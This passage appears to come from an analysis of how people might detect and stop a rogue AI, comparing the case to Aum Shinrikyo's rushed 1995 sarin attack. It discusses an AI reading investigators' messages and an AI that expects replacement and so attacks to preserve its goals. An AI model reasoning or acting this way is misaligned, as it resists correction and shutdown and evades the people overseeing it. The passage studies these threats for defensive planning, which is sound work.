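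In 1995, the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo expected a police raid and ordered the attack on the Tokyo subway to disrupt it. The cult's chemists made the sarin in a hurry, and its poor quality probably saved many lives.

Investigators therefore have a reason to keep their suspicions secret until they can act against all parts of a project at once. That is difficult if the AI can read their messages, and the players in RAND's exercises wanted secure communications that did not depend on compromised networks. Secrecy also conflicts with the promise to share alerts, because the news could leak from each additional recipient.

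Gruetzemacher hopes that strong preparations for a shutdown would deter an AI by making it less sure of success. This could work on an AI that can wait. One that expects its developers to replace it next month has little to lose by trying, unless it believes that its successor will share its goals. A failed attempt would give people much clearer evidence than a suspicious purchase would, provided they attributed the attack to an AI rather than to whoever had rented the building.
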